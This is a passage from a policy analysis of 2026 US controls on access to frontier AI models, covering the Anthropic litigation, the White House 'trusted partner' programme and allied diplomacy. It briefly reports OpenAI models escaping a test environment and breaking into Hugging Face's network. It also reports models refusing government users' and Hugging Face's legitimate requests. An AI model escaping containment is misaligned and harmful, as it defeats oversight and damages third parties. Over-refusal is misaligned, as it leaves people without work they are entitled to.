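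Lin ruled that these measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. The government gave its whole rationale in a four-page memorandum, written after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. It said Anthropic's risk level had risen partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government had first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a military operation, but it later dropped that argument, and the evidence showed that the company could not access a model once the military had installed it. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, the official who had written the memorandum emailed Anthropic about a new contract and wrote "we are very close here".

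The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second law, from 2018, and Anthropic had to challenge that designation in a different court, the federal appeals court in Washington (the DC Circuit). On 25 September, the court ruled for the government by two votes to one (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supported AI regulation. It also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

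The two courts partly answered different questions. A government can reasonably drop a supplier that will not accept its terms, and the appeals court was reviewing something close to that. The measures before Lin included telling every contractor to cut all commercial ties, which goes much further than replacing a supplier. But the courts also disagree about motive, and the difference in questions does not easily explain that disagreement. Lin thought that Anthropic's contracting position alone would not have led to the punishment. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the government, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

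The appeals court's ruling leaves the designation under the 2018 law in force, so the military and its contractors still cannot use Claude. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Whether the June order was retaliation

The legal test Lin applied is also useful for the June order, although her ruling covered only the actions of February and March, and Lutnick runs a different department from Hegseth. Once a company shows that its speech was a substantial motive for an official act, the government must show that it would have done the same thing anyway. For June, the question is whether Commerce would have sent this letter to a developer that the administration liked.

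Several facts suggest that it would not. Rozenshtein relayed reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. If Anthropic was right that a competitor's public model could find the same flaws, the risk alone does not explain why only Anthropic's models were banned. The order was also broader than the stated danger required. It initially locked out Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might have helped to fix the problem. Hegseth celebrated the order, writing that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have thrown the company out, though his post does not show that he had any part in the decision.

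The evidence on the other side is also substantial. A company with a stake in Anthropic's success reportedly raised the alarm. Other parts of the government had been working with Anthropic since April. That month, White House officials held friendly talks about Mythos Preview, and the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using it. The administration also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6, so it was willing to hold back a rival's model.

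OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties. If Sacks's account is correct, officials compelled Anthropic only because it had refused to act voluntarily. Anthropic's statement of 12 June does not mention an earlier request. The charge of retaliation depends more on whether officials made one, and how much time and detail they gave the company, than on anything Hegseth wrote afterwards.

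The government relented after 18 days, which is some evidence that it was not determined to cripple Anthropic, but it could still have been retaliating. A short ban can frighten a company and its competitors about as well as a long one. In the Pentagon dispute, Lin thought it plausible that officials would have quietly made a deal once they had punished the company in public, and she considered this consistent with retaliation.

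Officials most likely had a real security concern and handled it more harshly than they would have with a company they trusted. The public evidence is not enough to establish how much of that harshness came from political hostility. In the Pentagon case, Lin could compare the official memorandum with private emails and see that they did not match. For the June order, the public record consists only of a letter that gives no reasons, followed by competing accounts from people with an interest in the outcome. The most useful evidence would be Commerce's technical assessment of the bypass, especially if officials had run the same test on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Legion's lawsuit might have forced the government to produce it, but the case ended first.

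Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block a frontier model that outside testers found unacceptably dangerous. He also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Commerce used that power without providing such protection, and even if its officials acted in good faith, they left no public record to prove it.

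## The White House "trusted partner" programme

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department cut off Anthropic's foreign users. The order set up a gentler way to control early access, using voluntary review and "trusted partners" whom developers and officials choose together. Officials began clearing partners that month, five weeks before they finished writing the rules, which the White House has refused to publish.

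### What the order provides

Section 3 of the order directs several agencies to develop a classified test for whether a model is "covered". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying agency, decides which models are covered under that test. Keeping the test secret makes sense because a developer who knew its contents could train a model to score just below the threshold. But the secrecy also means that a company has to ask the government whether its model is covered, because it cannot work this out from public documents.

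Under the order, the government's access lasts for up to 30 days before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners". News stories, including O'Brien's, usually describe the 30 days as coming before public release, which can happen later. The order does not limit how long the partners may have the model before the public does. The longer that period lasts, the more a place on the list is worth to a business.

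The next clause lets developers "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners". It does not specify who decides if the two disagree, how many partners there should be, or how an organisation might apply.

The promise of help for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities is in a separate part of the order, Section 2, which gave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main civilian cyber-defence agency, 30 days to issue directives and guidance on this and other matters. Helping these institutions is the order's clearest public purpose, but nothing connects it to the partner list, so officials could comply without including a single hospital. The only grants clause covers applicants developing AI tools to find software flaws, so it offers more to a security company than to a hospital that wants to use the company's product.

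The order's statement that it creates no licensing requirement limits only what officials can do under section 3. Section 5 leaves their other legal powers intact, including the export controls that Commerce used on 12 June.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI was the first developer to go through something like this process, before it formally existed. According to The Information, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff on 24 June that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) traced the request to two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios also reported that the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of launch.

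The preview opened on 26 June to around 20 companies, a figure from Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI gave two different impressions of how they were chosen. Its public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), refers to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which suggests that the company picked them and then told officials. But Quartz (2026) reports that Altman told employees in a memo that the government was approving access customer by customer. The memo is probably more accurate, because Altman was explaining to his own staff how the launch would work, whereas the announcement also had to be acceptable to the officials it described.

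Officials had some grounds for caution. On one test of exploiting software flaws, OpenAI found that Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. But the limits also covered the cheaper models, Terra and Luna, and OpenAI described Terra's performance as competitive with GPT-5.5, which was already on sale. OpenAI also found that all three models improved at cyber tasks when they had more time to reason. That could justify a short pause for all of them, but it would be a weak reason for a long one.

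OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, which Fortune (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's position. But OpenAI was plainly reluctant. Altman announced the preview on social media with the words "Bad news", and the company objected to making such a process the long-term default, saying it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others who needed them. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch, and GPT-5.6 came out the next day.

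The partners' 13-day head start was long enough to patch some software or begin building a product, but it is unlikely to have changed any company's fortunes. The more important result is the precedent of an American developer letting officials vet its customers one at a time when no statute required it to.

### Gold Eagle and the partner lists

On 14 July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws, as section 2 of the order had called for. If dozens of organisations scan the same software with powerful models, many of them will find the same flaws and overwhelm the people who have to fix them with duplicate reports. The White House (2026) said Gold Eagle would cut duplicate scanning and send defenders a prioritised list of what to repair. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*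 (2026), it can coordinate repairs but does not order companies to make them, and the administration had not specified which agency would run it from day to day.

Three days later, CNBC reported that the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak would need government approval. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* also relayed a claim from a CNBC source that Gold Eagle would have the White House decide which companies could use new models. The official announcement does not mention this role, and the order covers partner selection in a separate section. The source may still have been right about what happened in practice, since an office that assigns scanning work needs to know who has the tools to do it.

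The White House's reply, which The Next Web also relayed, was that companies take part voluntarily and that officials do not approve releases.

The government later supplied better evidence. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, had sued for the framework and related records under the Freedom of Information Act. On 30 October ONCD sent it a letter and an index of everything the defendants were withholding. Bot Mutiny, a small website that follows AI disputes, summarised both documents in *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). Of the 30 records, 28 are messages telling AI labs which trusted partners officials had cleared to use a covered model before its release. All are emails except one letter from Commerce. The earliest dates from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's preview, and the latest from 17 September.

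Officials therefore do clear recipients, but the White House reply to CNBC could still be accurate in a narrow sense, because clearing a customer is not the same as approving a release. The programme is voluntary only for developers, who can decide whether to take part. A bank or hospital that wants early access cannot add itself to the list.

In the index, ONCD justified withholding the messages partly by saying that the trusted partners come from confidential customer lists submitted to it. Most likely, a lab proposes some of its customers and officials approve all or some of them. This would make it harder for an official to add a friend, although the friend could become a customer first, and it would not stop an official from removing an enemy. An organisation with no account at a leading lab would also have little chance of early access, however many people depend on it, even if nobody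 intended to exclude it.

### The August framework

The White House met the order's 1 August deadline for a written framework, which is seven pages long. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it.

On 4 August White House staff went through the framework with invited companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Reports differ on whether smaller firms attended. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) cited sources who mentioned a variety of smaller firms. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) quoted a source who said only a handful of companies attended. A month later, *Left-right coalition seeks release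 of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that smaller and open-source companies had generally been excluded from the administration's conversations. Possibly a few small firms attended but most did not.

What the public knows about the contents comes mainly from people briefed on the meeting, who talked to reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

| Question | Executive order, June | Framework as reported, August |
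|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Those that pass a classified threshold of cyber ability | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, with neither condition clearly defined |
| Who reviews them? | The NSA director designates them after consulting other officials | Officials from several parts of the administration |
| When should a developer submit a model? | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get it | As close to public release as possible |
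| Can the developer's own staff use it meanwhile? | Not addressed, beyond a mention of insider risk | Only to a limited extent, with secure storage and detailed access logs |
| Who can be a trusted partner? | Whoever the developer and the government select | Unclear |

The two definitions of a covered model do not match. A cyber threshold, even a secret one, is a number officials can apply equally to every developer, whereas two officials could reasonably disagree about whether the same model poses a "national security risk". If the reports are right, the framework gave reviewers more room to treat similar companies differently.

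It also leaves out open-weight models, as *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported. According to Axios, the document states that nothing in it should restrict open models after release. That is sensible, because nobody can recall a published model, but it doesn't explain why officials could not examine one before release. The exemption spares open developers a review, but some of them told Nolan that it could hurt them if customers came to prefer closed models that they saw as government-approved.

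Open models also limit the value of early access. On the day of CNBC's report, the Chinese lab Moonshot launched Kimi K3, an open model that matched or beat GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Fable on at least one independent benchmark. While the White House keeps a company waiting for a closed model, the company can use an open one that is nearly as good.

### Why firms did not know how to join

Developers and would-be users had different questions about the programme. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported worries in the industry that developers outside the briefing would stay out because they did not know what a review would require of them. Nolan found that even companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model or what would happen if they did.

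The order contains no process for applying to become a trusted partner. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* called membership possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". In hindsight, a bank's best move was probably to ask its AI supplier to nominate it, because the lists began with the labs' customers. Until the government put that in writing at the end of October, a bank could have learned it only from someone who already knew. Companies with lobbyists or a close relationship with a lab could have found out in June.

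In briefings with firms, officials said they would hold a public event later in August to promote the framework. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the White House still had not released the framework.

### The argument over secrecy

A reasonable argument for secrecy is that sophisticated attackers would learn from published criteria what reviewers check and what they miss. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* made this argument in September and noted that the administration itself had not made it publicly. A list of partners is sensitive too, since thieves could use it to identify which companies hold a powerful hacking tool that nobody else has yet.

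Neither point supports withholding all seven pages. The order already keeps the cyber test in a separate classified process, and an attacker would gain almost nothing from knowing how a hospital applies or how long officials take to answer. Naming partners cannot be overwhelmingly risky, because Anthropic named eleven in April. Even if officials kept every name secret, they could publish how many partners they had cleared in each sector, and how many they had refused.

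Twenty-eight organisations wrote to Trump on 9 September asking him to release the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories accepted that he might have to withhold some portions but asked for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They ranged from Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group, to Public Citizen, a progressive consumer organisation.

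They also wrote that if only the largest developers know the rules, the framework could entrench those developers' models and lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulator. This is plausible, but the direct effect on small labs is probably modest, because the framework reportedly covers only state-of-the-art closed models, which few small labs have. The greater danger for them, which Nolan's sources described, is that customers will treat government review as a seal of quality that a small lab cannot get.

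Senators Schiff, Gillibrand, Warner, Coons and Kelly had already written to six senior officials on 3 August (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). The letter contains nine questions and a request for an unclassified answer within 30 days. The senators asked what standards the administration applied, what legal authority it relied on, how a company could present technical evidence or appeal, and how officials would ensure consistent treatment of developers with comparable capabilities. They also asked how officials record any changes to a model that they demand informally, including under threat of export controls. Such records matter because courts and auditors cannot later examine a demand that nobody wrote down.

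The senators gave an example of the harm restricted access can do. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the network of another company, Hugging Face. Hugging Face had an urgent and legitimate need for a less restricted model to investigate the breach. The senators wrote that it had to use a Chinese model because the American ones refused too many of its requests.

They asked about access mainly from the developer's side, including which officials decide on customer access and when a model is risky enough to justify limiting it. They did not ask how officials choose between customers, which is where patronage would occur.

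Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, explained that Protect Democracy sued ONCD, Commerce, the Treasury and the science office on 1 September, after filing its original request in August. Two weeks later the group narrowed the request to four items, including the text of the framework, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority for the programme. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration refused the request in October, despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

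The government withheld all 60 pages it had found, citing national security, a 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information, commercial confidentiality and legal privilege. The only record it identified on the programme's legal authority was a draft of the executive order from 24 May that includes discussion with government lawyers, which it also withheld. A judge could still reject the government's claims.

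### Whether a voluntary programme can amount to a licence

A licence normally permits something that the law otherwise forbids, and no law forbids an American company to release a covered model without review. Critics on both left and right argue that the administration has created a licence anyway. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, makes the argument most fully.

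The think tank accepts that no single step created a licence, but its argument depends on the order of events. On 2 June Trump promised that review would be voluntary. On 12 June Commerce forced two Anthropic models off the market. On 26 June OpenAI agreed to hold back GPT-5.6, which it launched widely in July after the administration consented. OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a developer that fell out with the government, so its agreement is weak evidence that it felt free to refuse.

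Nobody has tested the system by refusing, which weakens the argument that it works as a licence. OpenAI may also have had its own reasons to cooperate. It wanted a repeatable process for later models, and helping officials through the first case was a good way to influence that process. Google made a cyber model available to the government before release in July, which fits either government pressure or self-interest. Some evidence also suggests that the administration did not set out to build a licence. According to The Next Web, an earlier plan for a mandatory 90-day review was changed to a voluntary 30-day one.

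On balance, the description fits the choice of customers better than it fits public release. There are 28 messages clearing named organisations as customers over nearly three months, but only one well-documented request and one reported approval concerning releases.

Formal licensing would have some advantages for the people now left out, because a licensing law would normally set criteria and give refused applicants reasons and some route of appeal. By denying that it creates a licence, the administration has avoided those duties while keeping much of a licensing authority's power. The Center for American Progress accepts that the government may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to authorise temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. The FRONTIER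 Act, a bipartisan bill, would put oversight in a civilian-led framework. Its co-sponsor, Representative Lori Trahan, argued that this work belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

### Whether officials have played favourites

The Center for American Progress imagines a White House that names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuses the Democratic National Committee. Nothing in the published order would prevent this. The White House could easily defend the decision in public because hackers do target party committees. Russian intelligence officers broke into the Democratic committee's systems in 2016. An official could admit one committee for a valid security reason and never act on the other.

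This would be harder in practice than the hypothetical suggests. If partners come from the labs' customer lists, a lab that had proposed both committees would notice that only one was approved, and it could complain or leak. Whether it would is uncertain, given the harm Anthropic had suffered from an open quarrel with the administration. The benefit would also depend on timing, since a 13-day head start would help a campaign much less in July than in October.

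All this shows that favouritism is possible, but there is little public evidence that it has happened. Nobody has identified an organisation that officials admitted for its loyalty or refused for its politics. Allen points to the administration's record of pressing companies for favours and retaliating against Anthropic, and a federal judge found unlawful retaliation in the Pentagon dispute. That record is a reason to distrust an unsupervised list, although it concerns decisions other than who is admitted to the programme.

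Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and an advocate of open models, met Trump and Lutnick in the last week of July. The framework, dated 31 July, exempts open models. The timing might interest an investigator, but it does not alone prove that Huang influenced the exemption. The exemption applies to every open developer, including firms with no ties to Nvidia, and officials had other reasons to adopt it. The meeting does show that a large company has a kind of access that small companies lack.

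Some of the evidence suggests that the administration did not intend the programme mainly to reward OpenAI and punish Anthropic. Officials invited Anthropic to the August briefing, even though the administration had treated it worse than any other developer. The first company they asked to delay a launch was OpenAI, which had no comparable feud with them.

The documented harm is that officials explained the rules to only some companies and chose partners from lists of the leading labs' existing customers. Both practices favour large and well-connected firms even if every official acts honestly. They would become patronage if officials kept them in place in return for money or loyalty.

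ONCD already has the records that could settle the matter, namely the customer lists that the labs submitted and the messages naming the partners it cleared. Someone who compared the two could see which names officials removed or added, and ask why. If officials cleared nearly everyone the labs proposed, there would be little reason to suspect political favouritism, and attention would turn to how the labs chose whom to propose. A judge in the Protect Democracy case, or a congressional committee whose staff have security clearances, could examine the records privately without publishing any names.

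Foreign governments are in a weaker position than any American applicant. Axios asked in August whether any of them could qualify as trusted partners, but could not find out. The European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not respond. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until it had made sure American systems were secure, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

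## How allied governments sought access

Allied governments asked Washington for dependable access to American models three months before it turned against British testers. The leaders of the G7 (the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan) met in Evian-les-Bains, France, on 15 June 2026, three days after the Commerce Department cut off foreign users of Anthropic's newest models. At the opening dinner, representatives of several members approached Howard Lutnick, who had signed the cutoff order, about a scheme to let "trusted partners" use the most advanced American models.

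### The proposal at Evian

The G7 idea shares only the name "trusted partners" with the White House programme, which gives its partners a model before release. The G7's partners would be foreigners seeking access to a model that Washington had closed to them altogether. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* described the talks as exploratory, with nothing agreed.

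The French president, Emmanuel Macron, pushed hardest for access. According to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026), he led the talks and discussed options with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared that it could be shut off at any moment (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, 2026). Diplomats argued that allies with better tools would build stronger defences against China. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, added that European and American financial systems are interconnected.

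These arguments support giving access to different recipients. If the aim is to keep customers confident in American products, any French company that pays should get access, including an advertising firm. The security argument applies to power companies, hospitals and banks, but only weakly to an advertising firm.

In their joint statement of 17 June, the leaders mostly commissioned studies. They asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) also quotes commitments to impartial evaluations, common assessment methods and more sharing of cyber threat information. These measures would help a government judge a model but do not oblige anyone to supply one.

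Macron expected progress on access within weeks. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the export controls, which restored what the allies had lost and removed much of the urgency. In mid-July Bitter still described the partner programme as a reported initiative, and nothing published since shows that it was created.

The closest thing to a follow-up came on 9 November, when nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) cites the Evian meeting as groundwork and calls for AI that is "widely available to all". It commits the signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to sharing information about incidents, but makes no promise about who may use the models. Developers agreed to support independent testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing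 arrangements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed, as did Britain, Canada, France and Japan, but the United States, which had imposed the June ban, did not.

### Countries or companies

A diplomat cited in Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) said the G7's trusted partners could be countries or companies. That choice determines who can show favouritism in granting access.

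Suppose the United States offers France thirty places. If it approves companies one at a time, American officials decide whether a French hospital group gets in, and the French government can only lobby them. Those officials probably know little about which French hospitals use the same records software. A company that owes its place to a foreign government may also hesitate to oppose that government.

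If the US government approves France as a country, French officials choose who gets access. They know French hospitals better than American officials do, and they answer to French courts and voters. But they also have ties to domestic companies. Many governments support a "national champion", a domestic company they want to see succeed in an important industry. Leicht warns that they protect such firms with tax privileges, public contracts and burdensome rules for foreign rivals. Early access to an American model would be another favour they could give these firms, and it would not appear in any budget.

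The firms that governments brought to Evian give some idea of who would ask for access. Bitter notes that the heads of leading AI companies from every G7 country attended the working session on the last day, along with one from India. Governments have good reason to consult AI developers, but hospitals, utilities and banks have the best claims to a defensive tool.

Software vendors, defence contractors and consultancies with good connections to their own governments would be more likely to be the main beneficiaries than AI developers. Washington would probably not let an ally pass a frontier model to a competing developer, such as France's Mistral, that might train its own model on its outputs.

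Country lists create a further problem for the European Union because they can treat its members differently. In 2025 the Biden administration proposed rules that sorted countries into categories for buying AI chips, with tighter limits for some EU members than for others. The Trump administration withdrew the rules before they took effect. *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 观察者网, describes the EU's worry that unequal treatment would disrupt its single market. Country lists for AI models would raise the same problem, because a bank's Paris office might be allowed to use a model that its Warsaw office could not. Granting access to the whole EU would avoid this, but the members would then have to agree on how to share it.

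### What three allies obtained

The European Commission wanted access to Anthropic's Mythos to study what the model might do to European systems. By 1 July it had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber but not to Mythos. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* quoted a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, who looked forward to "intensifying" talks with Anthropic about joining Project Glasswing. Anthropic had reportedly admitted ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to the project a month earlier. Both accounts can be true, since ENISA could be using Mythos to scan software while the Commission still waits to study it.

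GPT-5.5-Cyber was a respectable substitute, though probably weaker than Mythos at exploiting flaws. The terms on which the Commission uses it are not public.

The EU also sent a delegation to Washington to prepare a regular dialogue on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity. Regnier set one limit, saying the EU's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". The Trump administration dislikes Europe's technology rules, including the AI Act, and might ask for changes to them in exchange for access to models. Such a trade would give European hospitals a better defence, but their access would not depend on whether they could be trusted with the model.

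**Britain.** The government's AI Security Institute tested both Mythos Preview and Fable 5, so it probably knew these models better than any other allied public body did. Testing shows ministers what a model can do, but it does not repair a hospital's network. It also depends on goodwill, as Britain learned when the White House asked developers to hold back new models in September. The United States Studies Centre, a research centre in Sydney, relayed reports that Britain was lobbying for a list of approved countries whose users would get future models. If so, the government did not think its testing arrangements were enough. Much less is publicly known about which British companies have access.

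Australia waited two months for Mythos Preview, according to the United States Studies Centre. That matches the gap between Glasswing's launch in April and its expansion on 2 June, when Australian organisations reportedly joined. Ten days later, the Commerce Department's order closed Anthropic's newer models to them. The defence minister, Richard Marles, called the controls "teething problems", but the centre feared that Australia would face a long queue or a licensing system under which its access could be revoked abruptly.

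Australians still had some protection during the wait, because they received the same software updates as everyone else. The delay mattered more for software that only Australians use, such as a local bank's own systems, because no American member of Glasswing had reason to check it.

| | European Union | Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bodies with access | Commission (GPT-5.5-Cyber); ENISA (Mythos Preview, reported) | AI Security Institute, for testing | None named |
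| Companies with access | Unnamed organisations in France and Germany, among others | Unclear | Unnamed organisations |
| When | Both by 1 July | By June | From June, after a two-month wait |
| Known terms | None published | Voluntary on the developers' side | None published |

In every case the ally dealt with a company, under rules that the American government could change.

### Pax Silica

While asking for access to models, many of these governments were also joining Pax Silica, a State Department initiative to secure the minerals, energy, chips and factories AI depends on. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the American think tank ITIF, lists seven countries that signed the initiative's declaration in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories. A separate 2026 document, the AI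 Opportunity Statement, had 35 signatories. It commits them to favour growth over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

The EU joined Pax Silica on 25 June, nearly two weeks into the American ban on foreign users. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the gains as stronger chip supplies and new opportunities for European business, but does not mention access to models.

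Reporters at the Washington summit held that day noticed the contradiction. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who leads the initiative, told his guests that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reported that he did not respond to its questions about Anthropic. He did say that the United States was releasing its best models carefully so that friends and partners would not be attacked. That is a fair reason to delay a public release, since criminals would get the model too, but it does little to justify keeping the model from a partner's own cyber defenders.

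France disliked the project. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, relayed a Euronews report that French critics called it an attempt to "colonize Europe". The Commission answered that the declaration was a political statement and not legally binding, which means it creates no new legal duties or rights.

#### The San Francisco Declaration

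On 15 November, ten governments signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. The Commission was not ready to sign because EU members had not authorised it to negotiate until 11 November and could not finish their internal coordination in time. American officials expected the Commission to sign within days, together with Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands.

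The declaration's signatories agreed to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure such as ports, energy networks and communications. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) describes "sensitive technologies" as goods, software, materials and knowledge that would give a hostile country a military or economic advantage. The signatories also proposed five working groups on subjects ranging from pro-innovation policy to supply-chain hubs.

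The signatories stressed the importance of mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies. An Australian diplomat could cite this language in an argument with Washington but could not enforce it. The text names no model and does not limit the American power to withdraw one.

The allies also promised little. The Chinese news site 观察者网 noted that the text contains no common list of controlled technologies and no binding limits on exports to China. Some EU members still objected that the definitions were broad enough to let Washington press for new restrictions later, and they wanted objective criteria. The Americans wanted to call the technology "Super Intelligence", while the Commission wanted a note saying that it understood this to mean artificial intelligence, the term used in EU law. A footnote in the final text explains that, for some participants, the two terms mean the same thing.

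The initiative's most concrete benefits so far concern money and freight. The State Department announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, and in August it invited bids for a system to speed approved cargo through Panama. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of that money Congress had approved or the department had spent. It also asked how companies without trusted-shipper status would be treated, so the question of who qualifies for access now applies to freight as well as AI models.

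#### What the membership suggests

Two Gulf monarchies, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, signed in San Francisco, while France, Germany, Italy and Canada did not. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, lists the Emirates among the founders and Canada and the EU only as guests. This could suggest that Washington values partners for their capital and supply chains and cares little how they are governed.

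This argument has some merit, but the list is weak evidence for it. A supply-chain pact ought to choose members for their role in supply chains. Some democracies also stayed out by choice or, like the EU, were late with their paperwork. Usefulness does not fully explain the list, either. Taiwan is a democracy that makes the world's most advanced chips, yet Elcano lists it as a guest too, presumably because treating it as a country is diplomatically difficult.

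Better evidence comes from Axios, which reported that the White House no longer considers shared values and security interests enough for an alliance, and now asks how a partner can help the United States win the AI race. President Trump told Axios that "we are leading everybody by a lot" and that Europe should be "very careful". A government that thinks this way will find it natural to grant access to models as a reward for investment or minerals.

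By the autumn, Pax Silica membership had not visibly improved allies' access to American AI. The June order treated Britons and Emiratis alike as foreigners, despite their countries' membership. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios that trusted partners should help to set such controls "rather than having something that gets imposed". The Emirates had invested heavily in American AI, and Sharaf's complaint was much the same as the Europeans'.

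### Models that Washington cannot withdraw

Allies have less to fear from being refused access if they have a good alternative, and the strongest alternatives are Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3. China quickly saw a diplomatic opening. Stan (2026), in *China pitches free AI for the developing world*, reported that China's top diplomat called for a global organisation for AI cooperation the same week the G7 was debating access to American models.

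Leicht warns against relying on open models because they are usually a generation behind the best and because Chinese developers might stop publishing them once other countries depend on them. The second danger is real but limited, since a country would keep every model it had already downloaded and lose only later ones. Chicago Policy Review adds that turning to China would replace one dependence with a deeper one. This argument is convincing for services that run on Chinese computers but less so for models downloaded to a country's own servers, although someone would still have to check those models for hidden flaws.

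Running a large open model also takes a lot of computing power, and most of the best chips are American. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* notes that Europe's planned "gigafactories", which are large public-private computing centres, would probably still buy their chips from Nvidia. An ally that replaces American models with open ones therefore avoids American export controls on models but is still exposed to those on chips.

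Domestic models are the other option. France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere. The United States Studies Centre finds that France, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea, India and Switzerland have invested billions in domestic AI, but that none has produced a model comparable to the leading American or Chinese ones.

How much this weakens Washington's leverage depends on what the model is used for. A tax office summarising letters can use last year's model, so a threat to withhold this year's would have little effect. In cybersecurity, defenders need to keep up with attackers. A hospital with the best open model can roughly match criminals using the same model, but not a hostile state with a better one. Washington's leverage is therefore greatest over security agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, which have the strongest public claim to access.

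Using that leverage also weakens it. Chicago Policy Review argues that broad or unpredictable restrictions push allies to build alternatives that would free them from dependence. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs for Cohere, told Axios that governments had decided to work with the American ecosystem where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells one of the alternatives, but the EU's spending plans are consistent with his account.

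### Bargaining for imports or building at home

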